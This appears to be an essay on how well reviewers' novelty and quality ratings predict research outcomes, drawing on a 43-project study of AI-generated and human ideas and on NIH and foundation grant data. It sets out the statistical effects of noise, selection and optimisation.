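| Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation | AI | 5.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

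The two ideas with the lowest novelty ratings were the most effective. The five ideas rated 6.0 for novelty ranged in effectiveness from 2.3 to 5.8. Across all eight ideas, the correlation between novelty and effectiveness is −0.36, with an interval from −0.85 to 0.46. With so few ideas, and novelty ratings that differ by at most one point, we can't tell whether novelty helps or hurts.

In this table, feasibility has a correlation of 0.54 with effectiveness, higher than novelty or expected effectiveness. Reviewers in the ideation study had given feasibility almost no weight in their overall scores. The interval for the correlation runs from −0.26 to 0.90, so the result is only a reason to check the same correlation in all 43 projects.

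### Why the AI ideas lost ground

Reviewers of an untested proposal often assumed it would work. One reviewer of Conceptual Pivot Prompting, an AI idea for reducing social bias, wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The same reviewer admitted that the method might not work and might teach nobody anything. A score given on this assumption measures how good the paper would be if the idea succeeded, not how likely it is to succeed.

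Si and colleagues sorted the comments on each idea into ten categories and found that reviewers of the finished projects almost always discussed the results, and paid much more attention to the design of the experiments than reviewers of the proposals had. They gave one AI idea a low overall score because it hardly improved on a simple prompt asking for empathy. They criticised others for comparing the method only with the weakest baselines, using different metrics from earlier work, or needing too much computing power. Reviewers of the proposals could have noticed some of these problems in the detailed experiment plans, but they seldom did.

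Some AI ideas also called for experiments that the executors could not afford. In six of them, the executors replaced human judges of a model's answers with automatic scoring. One proposal was to have native speakers of several languages assess how well a model adapted to their culture, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The executor used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. These six ideas do not explain the overall result, because the average fall for AI ideas is slightly larger without them: 1.11 points instead of 1.05 for novelty, and 1.92 instead of 1.88 for effectiveness.

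The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the methods had not changed. Some ideas may have become less novel between the two reviews, since the second group of reviewers could count anything published before December 2024 as existing work, though the human ideas' scores barely fell over the same period. Disappointing results may also have lowered the novelty scores, especially since the scale describes high novelty partly in terms of impact. Or some AI ideas may have seemed novel because they were vague, and looked more ordinary once an executor filled in the details. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

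Luck in the original ratings probably contributed to the fall in effectiveness scores. In the full ideation study, reviewers gave AI ideas about 5.5 for expected effectiveness and human ideas about 5.1. The executed AI ideas had averaged 6.0, and the executed human ideas 4.8. If this larger gap arose because the executed AI ideas happened to get generous reviewers and the human ideas harsh ones, new reviewers would have narrowed it even without any experiments. This could account for up to about 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which AI ideas fell further than human ideas. It doesn't help explain the fall in novelty scores, because the executed AI ideas had about the same lead in novelty as AI ideas in the full study.

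### From proposal to result: Differential Confidence Mapping

Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers. Differential Confidence Mapping, one of the AI ideas, was a proposal for correcting this by asking a model to compare questions. A model should be more confident that it can name the capital of France, for example, than the country's third-largest city. The method has four main steps:

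1. Write several variants of each question, some of them harder or on a slightly different subject.
2. Ask the model which question in a pair it is more confident of answering correctly.
3. Combine these comparisons into a map of the model's confidence.
4. Find where a new question belongs on the map, and adjust the model's stated confidence accordingly.

Reviewers of the proposal gave it 6.0 for novelty, 6.0 for excitement and 5.0 for expected effectiveness. The executor built it with questions from several standard tests. One language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the variants, and another, GPT-4o, answered the questions and rated its own confidence. The proposal had left the last step open, so the executor had to choose a formula for it:

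adjusted confidence = stated confidence − *e*^(−*αd*).

Here *d* is the distance on the map between the new question and the nearest known one, and *α* controls how quickly the correction shrinks with distance. A simple statistical model then turned the adjusted confidence into a probability of being correct.

The executor compared the method with two established methods. The first, which the paper calls temperature scaling, applies the same kind of statistical model to the stated confidence without any map. The second asks the model each question several times and uses the agreement among its answers as the confidence. In the results below, calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The last column measures how well the model does when it can skip the questions where its confidence is lowest, so higher is better.

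| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy when skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.814 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Repeated answers | 0.818 | 0.019 | 0.7 |
| Confidence map, *α* = 1,000 | 0.812 | 0.007 | 0.6 |
| Confidence map, *α* = 1,100 | 0.814 | 0.006 | 0.8 |
| Confidence map, *α* = 1,200 | 0.808 | 0.019 | 0.8 |

The map improved only the last measure, and it did worse than repeated answers on that measure when *α* was 1,000. Reviewers gave the project 2.3 for effectiveness and 2.3 overall, which is close to a strong rejection on the study's scale. Its excitement score fell to 3.5, but its novelty score rose slightly, to 6.3. Both groups of reviewers rated its novelty similarly, but the first group's novelty rating gave no indication of whether the project would work.

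The formula may be part of the reason. With *α* at 1,100, it reduces confidence by only about 0.00002 for a question 0.01 away from its nearest neighbour. Unless new questions almost coincide with known ones, the map changes almost nothing and the method is essentially temperature scaling. That would explain why the two methods had nearly identical accuracy and calibration error. A different formula might have done better, so the low score doesn't prove that a map of confidence is useless. The proposal earned a 6 for novelty even though it left such details undecided.

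The most effective of the eight printed projects was a much simpler human idea for making a language model behave as though it had forgotten a dangerous subject, without retraining it. One copy of the model checks whether a question concerns the subject, a second answers harmless questions, a third deflects the others, and a fourth checks the final answer. Reviewers of the proposal gave it only 4.0 for expected effectiveness.

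On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the system reduced the model's accuracy from 70.9% to 26.3%, about the same as guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. The drop on the biology questions was almost guaranteed, because the system caught 99% of the forbidden questions and was designed to answer them at random. A researcher could have predicted much of this success from the proposal, but the reviewers evidently didn't. They gave the project 7.0 for effectiveness after seeing the results.

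### Objections to the study

Forty-three projects are enough to detect a large change in average scores but too few to measure a modest correlation. A study would need about 85 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. At the pay and hours per project in Si and colleagues' study, the executors alone would cost about $226,000 and work nearly 8,800 hours.

Differences between executors add to the uncertainty, because only one person executed each idea and a project's score depends on that person's skill and effort as well as on the idea. Executors of AI ideas rated their familiarity with the topic slightly higher than executors of human ideas did (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9) but worked fewer hours (93.7 on average, compared with 112.6). Reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality, so poor execution probably does not explain why the AI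 ideas' scores fell as a group. Differences in execution matter more for the correlations, since a careless executor can ruin a good idea from either source. Giving each idea to two executors would show how much of a project's score depends on who does the work.

The scores before and after execution also came from different reviews, mostly by different people. Stricter reviewers in the second round would have lowered scores for both human and AI ideas, so strictness can't explain why only the AI ideas fell so far on novelty, excitement and effectiveness. But the study can't separate the effect of seeing results from the effect of changing reviewers. Si and colleagues could have separated them by having some second-round reviewers score the original proposals as well.

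There is slight doubt about whether the reviews were fully blind, because two of the eight printed papers name the source of their idea in the acknowledgements. One names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other a human researcher. Executors did not know the source when they received their ideas, so they presumably added these lines after the reviews.

A more basic objection is that researchers rarely carry out an idea exactly as first written. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, traced eight projects in machine learning and language processing and found that a specific result or paper had prompted the decisive change in each. One team wanted to generate text from tables with only a few hundred training examples. They started with a network that could either produce a word or copy one from the table. They concluded from their first results that copying was easy to learn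 from so few examples but fluent language was not, so they kept the copying part and replaced the rest with a language model already trained on other text.

The executors in the 43-project study could not make a change like this, because the team had forbidden substantial changes to the method. The rule was necessary for a fair test of the original ideas, but as a result the execution scores measure only how well the first version of each idea worked. A novel idea with a poor first result might still have succeeded after two or three revisions, and the study can't show whether novelty ratings predict that kind of success.

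More recently, Li and Chen compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten of the 26 pairs, and access to a literature search did not prevent this. Because the rewrites have no measured outcomes, some may really have been better, and the comparison does not replicate the 43-project study. It does fit the observation that untested claims can make a proposal look better.

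The topic was also narrow. Every idea was a prompting method that one person could test within three months, which excluded projects that need new data, large training runs or years of work. Novelty may matter more in such projects, or carry greater risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also more than two years old, and current models might avoid some of its mistakes, such as proposing datasets that don't exist. This makes the comparison between human and AI ideas dated, but it affects the correlations for human ideas less, because those depend on how well people can judge other people's proposals.

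## How noise and selection weaken the link between score and outcome

The near-zero correlations in the 43-project study may mean that novelty ratings contain no information about how an idea will turn out. The ratings could also contain some information that is obscured by random error or by the way institutions choose which ideas to execute. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named study, and the calculations are based on the assumption that scores and outcomes follow bell curves.

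### Noise in ratings and outcomes

Suppose that every idea has a true novelty score, which a very large panel would agree on, and a true result, which many repeated executions would reveal. One reviewer's score is the true score plus an error. Random errors widen the spread of the scores without making them follow the outcome any more closely, so the correlation shrinks. Noise in the measured outcome does the same. Statisticians call this attenuation:

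observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.18, or about 0.21. The ratings would then seem to account for less than 5% of the variation in outcomes instead of 25%.

Executing more ideas would give a more precise estimate of the observed correlation, 0.21, but as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out, no increase in the number of observations removes the shortfall. Using three reviewers per idea would raise the reliability of the ratings to 0.56 and the observed correlation to 0.29. An unlimited number of reviewers would raise the correlation only to 0.39, because the outcomes would still be noisy.

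*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality* (2026) reports that two grant reviewers' scores often correlate at between 0.2 and 0.4. If the reviewers' errors are random, one reviewer's score can't correlate with any outcome at more than the square root of that figure, or 0.45 to 0.63.

Noise in the ratings could explain much of the 43-project study's result. If a single novelty rating has a reliability of 0.2, similar to overall scores at some of the Norwegian funders, the average of three ratings before execution would have a reliability of 0.43, and the average of four afterwards would have a reliability of 0.5. Even if the two panels' true scores matched perfectly, the observed correlation would be only 0.46. The upper end of the pooled interval for novelty was 0.27, so under these assumptions a true correlation of almost 0.6 would be compatible with the data. The study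 is therefore good evidence that small panels' ratings were of little use, but much weaker evidence about novelty itself.

The formula doesn't allow for errors that the two sets of scores share, which can raise a correlation instead of lowering it.

### Range restriction

Funders usually learn the outcomes only of the ideas they chose. As *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) notes, researchers often have little access to rejected proposals, and some studies analyse only the accepted ones. Those proposals all had high scores, so there is little variation left with which to predict anything. If *r* is the correlation in the full pool, the correlation among the selected ideas is

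*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *u* is the spread of scores among the selected ideas divided by the spread in the full pool. The top of the fraction shrinks because a narrower range of scores predicts a narrower range of outcomes. The bottom hardly changes, because most of the variation in outcomes comes from things the score doesn't predict, and selection leaves that part alone. With *r* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.4, the result is 0.16/√0.8656, or about 0.17.

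Researchers who study hiring have the same problem, since employers see the job performance only of the people they hire. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, calculated how much spread remains after selection. The last column below applies the formula to their figures, for a correlation of 0.4 in the full pool:

| Share selected | Spread remaining (*u*) | Correlation among those selected |
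|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.13 |

These figures apply when the score alone decides which ideas pass. If ideas are selected on some other basis, the score's range shrinks only to the extent that the score is related to that basis. In the 2024 ideation study, novelty correlated at about 0.7 with the overall score. If a funder took the top tenth by overall score, the spread of novelty ratings would fall to 0.76 of its original size, according to Sackett and colleagues' figures, compared with 0.41 if the funder selected on novelty itself.

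Range restriction probably had little effect on the 43-project study, because reviewers' scores weren't used to choose which ideas to execute. It matters much more in research on grants, including studies of funded NIH applications.

### Selection on a sum

Committees rarely select ideas on one quality alone. Suppose that novelty and feasibility are unrelated in the full pool, and that a committee selects the ideas whose two scores add up to at least 12. An idea that scores 4 for novelty needs at least 8 for feasibility, while one that scores 8 for novelty needs only 4. Among the selected ideas, the more novel ones will tend to be less feasible, even though novelty doesn't make an idea harder to execute.

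If the two qualities have equal spread and equal weight, their correlation among the selected ideas is

−(1 − *u*²) / (1 + *u*²),

where *u* is now the remaining spread of the total. When the top half of ideas pass, the correlation is about −0.47. When only the top tenth pass, it is about −0.71.

In *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, McElreath uses this effect to explain why newsworthy studies might seem less trustworthy than dull ones. If grant and journal reviewers care about both newsworthiness and trustworthiness, selection is enough to produce the pattern. *Haunted DAGSs* (2023) repeats his example with simulated proposals and calls the effect Berkson's paradox, the general name for an association that selection creates.

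Selection can also distort the relationship between novelty and success. Suppose feasibility has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and novelty has none. Among the top tenth of ideas by total score, novelty would have a correlation of about −0.17 with the outcome, because the more novel ideas would tend to be less feasible. A researcher who had data only on funded projects might conclude that novelty is harmful. If novelty and feasibility each had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, the correlation for novelty would fall to about 0.07 among the selected ideas.

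Which qualities become negatively correlated after selection depends on what reviewers reward. Reviewers in the ideation study gave feasibility almost no weight in their overall scores, so selecting on those scores would hardly change the correlation between feasibility and novelty. They did reward expected effectiveness, which had a correlation of 0.357 with novelty. We calculate from the study's correlations that this would fall to about −0.05 among the top tenth of ideas by overall score.

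### Picking the highest score

Someone who has 100 ideas and can afford to execute one will probably take the idea with the highest score. On average, the highest of 100 scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The idea's expected outcome is only *r* times as far above the average outcome, where *r* is the correlation between the scores and the outcomes. The table gives the expected outcome, in standard deviations from the average, for three values of *r*:

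| | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen idea | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Expected outcome, *r* = 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Expected outcome, *r* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected outcome, *r* = −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.32 |

If ratings correlate with outcomes at 0.2, the top-rated idea of 100 should do better than about 69% of the pool. That is useful, but the idea's expected outcome is much less impressive than its score. When ratings predict this weakly, improving them can help more than generating more ideas. Ten times as many ideas would raise the top-rated idea's expected outcome from 0.50 to 0.65 standard deviations above average, while raising the correlation to 0.3 would bring it to 0.75 with the original 100 ideas.

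If the correlation between score and outcome is −0.1, picking the top-scored idea from a larger pool tends to give a worse outcome. A study of 43 ideas can't reliably distinguish a correlation of −0.1 from one of 0.2.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if we estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, we should expect the result to fall short of the estimate, even if no estimate is biased. This is because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. In one of the paper's examples, three options are equally good, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high.

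The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better. If the true values are 1 apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, but that estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. The 0.54 figure comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which originally gave 0.22.

A blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), emphasises that choosing the option with the highest estimate may be a good decision, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate. A funder may be right to pick the top-scored idea, but shouldn't promise a result that matches the score.

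Choosing among finished experiments causes the same problem. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) note that companies tend to overestimate the effects of the product changes they choose to launch after randomised tests. A research team that tries 20 methods and reports the best result should expect a lower result when it tests that method again.

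Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and further the noisier it is. For reviewers' ratings, a simple version is

adjusted score = average + reliability × (score − average).

Suppose the average idea scores 5 and a single rating has a reliability of 0.2. An idea with an 8 from one reviewer gets an adjusted score of 5.6. An idea with an average of 7 from four reviewers gets 6.0, because the average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.5. The second idea is the better choice, although its original score is lower. If every idea has the same number of equally reliable reviewers, the adjustment makes expectations more realistic but doesn't change the ranking.

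### Raising the score on purpose

So far, the set of ideas has been fixed. But if applicants or automated systems learn what raises the score, they will produce different ideas, and the old correlation between score and outcome may no longer hold. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people use it as a target.

Suppose reviewers give higher novelty ratings both to original methods and to vague, confident descriptions. Original methods do slightly better when executed, so ratings correlate with outcomes at 0.2. A developer then tunes an idea generator until its average rating rises by two standard deviations. If the old relationship held, outcomes would improve by 0.4 standard deviations. But wording is easier to change than the quality of a method. If the whole increase came from wording, outcomes wouldn't improve, and they would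 get worse if vagueness made the ideas harder to execute.

Tuning a system to novelty scores, as some developers already do, causes a more serious problem than the optimizer's curse. Moving the scores towards the average corrects for random error, but it can't fix the errors from tuning, which all point in the same direction. Anyone who tunes a system this way therefore has to execute some of the tuned ideas to find out whether the scores still predict anything.

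### When to correct a correlation

Researchers can reverse the attenuation formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the first example, 0.21 becomes 0.5 again. The correction is legitimate if the question is whether novelty itself is related to success. Schumacker explains in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that it helps to show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated, but that it doesn't improve the measures or their predictive power.

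A funder who has to choose among proposals next month needs a different figure. The corrected correlation of 0.5 describes an ideal panel that makes no random errors, but the funder has to use the actual panel. Noise in the outcome measure is another matter, because the funder cares about the real result and not about errors in measuring it. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, therefore recommend correcting for errors in the outcome but not for errors in the predictor. In the example, this gives 0.5 × √0.3, or 0.27. All three figures are correct, but they answer different questions:

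| Correlation | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | An ideal panel and the true outcome |
| 0.27 | The actual panel and the true outcome |
| 0.21 | The actual panel and the measured outcome |

A correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. If a researcher put the reliability of the ratings at 0.1 when it was 0.3, the corrected correlation would be 0.87 instead of 0.5. Estimates from selected proposals are especially risky because they can be zero, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee warn in *When zero may not be zero* (2021). The correction would then require dividing by zero.

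The formula also treats all disagreement as random error. If only one reviewer judges the quality that matters and the others judge something else, the correction doesn't measure how well that reviewer predicts success.

A researcher can legitimately correct for range restriction if they know how widely scores varied in the full pool and how the selection worked. An overall acceptance rate isn't enough. Sackett and colleagues describe 174 American colleges that, on average, offered places to 62% of applicants. If offers had depended only on scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, the correct adjustment would have been to multiply the spread of scores by 1.54. The actual figure was 1.2, because the colleges also considered other things.

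Mistakes of this kind misled hiring researchers for decades. An influential review in 1998 put the correlation between cognitive tests and job performance at 0.51, and Sackett and colleagues' revised estimate is 0.31. Earlier researchers often applied corrections from studies of job applicants to studies of existing employees, whose scores usually varied almost as much as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues advise correcting only with good information about the spread of scores, and otherwise acknowledging that the uncorrected correlation may be too low. The same advice suits studies of novelty ratings, since a funder could waste a lot of money by relying on an inflated correlation.

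### When a weak score is worth using

A noisy panel can still be much better than a lottery. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, converted reviewers' reliability into error rates. For NIH applications, with about three reviewers each and 18% selected, they estimated that about 40% of the selected applications were not in the true top 18%, compared with 82% under a lottery. The estimate assumes that reviewers judge the right quality and make only random errors, so the real error rate is probably higher. Most of the errors involve applications close to the cutoff, where a wrong choice makes little difference.

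Whether a weak score is worth the time it takes to collect depends mainly on how long execution takes. Suppose a funder has 100 ideas, and an idea counts as a success if its outcome would be among the ten best. At the times from Si and colleagues' studies, reviewing every idea three times would take 160 hours, and executing ten ideas would take 1,030. Without reviews, the funder could use the same 1,190 hours to execute between 11 and 12 randomly chosen ideas, which would produce 1.16 successes on average.

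If the panel's average score has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, the ten top-scored ideas should contain about 1.7 successes, and the reviews are well worth the time. They remain worth it as long as the correlation is above about 0.05. At zero, the funder can expect 1.0 successes, the same as from a lottery, so the 160 hours of reviewing are wasted. At −0.1, the funder can expect about 0.7, fewer than from a lottery.

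With a correlation of 0.2, these reviews are worthwhile only if executing an idea takes more than about 22 hours. If an automated system could execute an idea with the equivalent of one hour's work, trying all 100 ideas would take less work than having people review them. Automated reviews would also reduce the work of screening, but selecting ideas by a score that correlates negatively with the outcome is harmful even if the score takes no work to produce.

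A weak score is also more useful when combined with others. If two uncorrelated scores each have a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, their sum has a correlation of 0.28. Sackett and colleagues found that individual hiring measures were weaker than researchers had believed, but that combinations of up to five common ones still had an average correlation of 0.47. Novelty ratings could be worth collecting for the same reason, if they add information the other scores lack.

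The funder in this example needs to know the correlation between score and outcome, or at least its sign, before relying on the score. It could find out by reserving part of the budget for ideas chosen at random, including some with low scores. Their outcomes would show how well the score predicts success across the whole pool, without any correction for range restriction.

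## Grant and conference scores compared with later results

Funding agencies and conferences have recorded reviewers' scores for decades, and researchers have compared these scores with the publications, citations and patents that followed. These comparisons cover far more projects than the 43-project study, but nearly all of them use overall scores, in which novelty is only one factor.

### How the NIH scores an application

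The most common NIH research grant, the R01, typically supports one project for up to five years. A panel of scientists called a study section reviews the applications in its field, and three reviewers read each one in depth. Their preliminary scores determine which applications the whole panel discusses, usually the better half. Panel members then give each of these an overall impact score from 1 (best) to 9, and the NIH multiplies the average by ten. An application's percentile is the share of the study section's applications that scored at least as well, so a low percentile is good. An NIH institute makes the final decision and generally funds applications in order of percentile until its money runs out.

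In 2010 the NIH introduced separate scores for five criteria, one of which was innovation. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, analysed 123,707 applications from the first four years. The last two columns below show what went with a one-point improvement on one criterion when the other four stayed the same:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Improvement in overall score (10 to 90) | Odds of funding multiplied by |
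|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.84 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Innovation | 0.61 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Investigators | 0.53 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Environment | 0.44 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

NIH reviewers' overall scores depended far more on approach, which covers the proposed methods, than on innovation. Innovation had a correlation of 0.61 with the overall score largely because innovative applications also tended to score well for approach and significance. In the 2024 ideation study, by contrast, reviewers' overall scores followed novelty closely and hardly depended on feasibility. NIH reviewers may care more about methods because they judge expensive projects that last for years.

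An NIH percentile therefore mostly reflects reviewers' opinion of the methods, and how well it predicts later results is little evidence of how well innovation scores do. Suppose overall scores have a correlation of 0.1 with later citations. Given the correlation of 0.61 between innovation and overall scores in the table, the correlation between innovation scores and citations could mathematically be anything from −0.73 to 0.85.

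### One set of grants, two conclusions

The largest study of NIH scores is Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015), which Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints with notes. The study covers 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. All of them predate the separate innovation scores, so the data include no such scores to compare with later results.

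Li and Agha counted the publications from each grant within five years, the citations to those publications up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. To test whether reviewers add anything to what an applicant's record already shows, they compared grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications, grants, experience and institution. A percentile one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) went with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The difference in citations was 19% without any adjustments, so most of it remained after them.

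The grant scores best predicted exceptional results. A percentile score 10 points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited of their year. But after adjusting for the applicant's record, better scores were not associated with fewer rarely cited papers.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, percentiles accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. If we pick one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better percentile about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced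 no citations at all.

Both findings can be true because one concerns averages and the other concerns individual grants. The line that Fang and colleagues fitted falls by 9.6 citations for each percentile point, so a grant at the 5th percentile should receive about 96 more citations than one at the 15th. That is a third of the average of 291 in Li and Agha's data, but citations to individual grants had a standard deviation of 574, six times the difference. An agency that funds 1,000 grants at the 5th percentile instead of the 15th can expect about 96,000 more citations, while a panel choosing between one application at each percentile can do hardly better than chance at picking the one that will be cited more.

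However, Fang and colleagues went too far in concluding that percentiles from 3 to 20 don't discriminate. Part of their evidence was that they found no significant difference between grants at neighbouring percentiles. With about 5,000 grants at each percentile, the standard error of such a difference is about 12 citations, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 9.6. The steady decline in citations across the whole range is much better evidence, and it is too large to be chance.

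The relationship between percentiles and citations might still have other causes. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding became more competitive, so newer grants tended to have both better percentiles and more citations. Fang and colleagues did not adjust for the year, but Li and Agha did and still found the relationship.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and the agency could choose among them by lottery. If the agency had money for half of these, the lottery winners would have an average percentile of about 10, compared with about 5 if it funded the best-scored half. At 9.6 citations per percentile point, grants chosen by lottery would average about 48 fewer citations. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much reviewing the lottery saves, and reviewers would still have to find the top 20%.

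### The objection to citations as a test

In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue that no study of this kind can validate the NIH's reviews. Both worked at the NIH centre that manages most of those reviews, which gave them a stake in the question but also access to the records. They examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17.4%.

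Their first objection is range restriction, since 97% of the funded applications were at the 30th percentile or better. In their example from pilot selection, a test's correlation with success in training fell from 0.64 to 0.18 when it was calculated from only the top 13% of applicants. Correcting the NIH figures for this would be risky because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship across the whole pool, and a line that fell by 9.6 citations per point would drop below zero citations well before the 50th percentile.

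The NIH's institutes also don't follow the scores exactly. About 15% of the funded applications in Lindner and Nakamura's data had worse scores than others the institutes rejected. Staff picked these applications because they seemed promising. Institutes also negotiate changes before funding a project, and they cut budgets and shortened projects more when the percentile was worse. The original application's score may therefore not describe the project that scientists carried out. The 43-project study avoided this problem by forbidding changes to the method.

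These objections explain why a score that predicts results might appear not to, but they don't explain why Li and Agha found a positive relationship. If staff pick the best of the poorly scored applications and help to fix them, the gap in results between well scored and poorly scored projects should shrink. Smaller budgets for the poorly scored projects would widen the gap, though, and the data don't show which effect is larger.

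The objection that exaggerated findings can attract more citations is harder to answer. Lindner and Nakamura add that scientists often cite papers to support an argument. If reviewers are also drawn to striking claims, their scores could predict citations without predicting good science. This is a particular problem for novelty ratings, because a surprising claim can look novel to a reviewer and later attract citations whether or not it is true. Li and Agha's patent results help a little, since companies have some reason to care whether a finding works, but a patent, like a citation, doesn't show that the finding was replicated.

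According to Lindner and Nakamura, a proper test would require funding applications at random, leaving the projects unchanged, and measuring whether the results were valid as well as influential.

### Poorly scored and unfunded projects

Institutes sometimes fund grants out of score order, which provides some evidence about how poorly scored applications turn out. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had percentiles worse than 50, and among these, worse scores went with more citations. An application at the 70th percentile probably needed an unusually strong case to get funded, so the result may show only that staff recognised good projects the reviewers had missed. It doesn't show that the reviewers had the ranking backwards.

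Other researchers compare funded applicants with unfunded ones. Gallo and Glisson reviewed 48 studies. Of those with an unfunded comparison group, 91% found at least some evidence that reviews predict success, compared with 71% of those without one. The first figure may be higher partly because these studies cover a wider range of quality. But a grant pays for staff and equipment, so funded applicants might publish more even if grants were awarded at random.

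Some studies avoid this problem by comparing what applicants had published before the decision. Most of these found that successful applicants already had better records, although the best of the unsuccessful applicants were often just as good. But reviewers can see an applicant's record and may simply reward it, so these comparisons don't show whether reviewers can judge an idea.

Gallo and Glisson also reanalysed 227 biomedical grants of about $1 million each and found that a third had produced no publications by the time they closed. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, the unproductive grants had a median score of 1.9 and the productive ones 1.7. Grants with worse scores were unproductive somewhat more often, but the relationship was statistically significant only after they removed one outlier. They conclude that reviewers can separate good proposals from poor ones but have trouble separating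 excellent from good.

### Reviewers who know the subject

Panel scores hide differences between reviewers. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, obtained the individual scores behind the Novo Nordisk Foundation's decisions, from 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals. Each reviewer gave a single score per proposal. The foundation's guidelines included novelty among the criteria, but reviewers did not rate it separately.

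To measure expertise, Franzoni and colleagues used a language model to compare the text of each proposal with the reviewer's publications. They counted the closest quarter of matches as expert, so the same reviewer could be an expert on one proposal and not on another. An endocrinologist's publications, for example, were close to a proposal on treating pre-diabetes but far from one on brain disorders.

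They also tried to correct for having outcomes only for funded proposals. They estimated each proposal's chance of funding and used it to adjust the relationship between scores and results. This method requires a variable that affects funding but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. They chose the number of proposals a reviewer had to score that month, which ranged from 1 to 189. This choice is questionable because busy months may also be months with large calls that attract different kinds of projects. However, experts' scores also predicted results better than other reviewers' scores in a simpler analysis without the correction.

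Reviewers' scores overall were at best weakly related to later publications, citations and public attention. Only experts' scores predicted any of these outcomes, and they predicted all three. Franzoni and colleagues ranked the scores and divided them into five equal groups. An expert score one group worse was associated with 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* did not give more predictive scores, although they seemed to have more influence on funding.

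Experts nevertheless made larger errors on average. Franzoni and colleagues measured error as the gap between the quintile in which a reviewer placed a proposal and the quintile in which its results later fell. Experts were more accurate than other reviewers when they gave low scores, but less accurate when they gave the highest ones. Larger errors can accompany better prediction. If three projects end up in the third, fourth and fifth quintiles, where the first is best, an expert who placed them in the first, second and third has the order right but is two quintiles too generous each time. A reviewer who placed all three in the fourth is closer on average, but doesn't help the funder choose among them.

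A preference for novelty doesn't seem to explain the experts' optimism. Franzoni and colleagues computed novelty from the references in some of the proposals and found that experts did not generally favour the more novel ones. Experts may instead overestimate the importance of their own field, or promote it deliberately. A funder could still use experts' scores to rank proposals within a field, but be more cautious about using them to compare proposals from different fields.

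Specialists at the Norwegian funders disagreed with one another more than general panel members did. The Novo Nordisk results suggest that a specialist's score can still predict the outcome better than a generalist's.

### Two committees for the same paper

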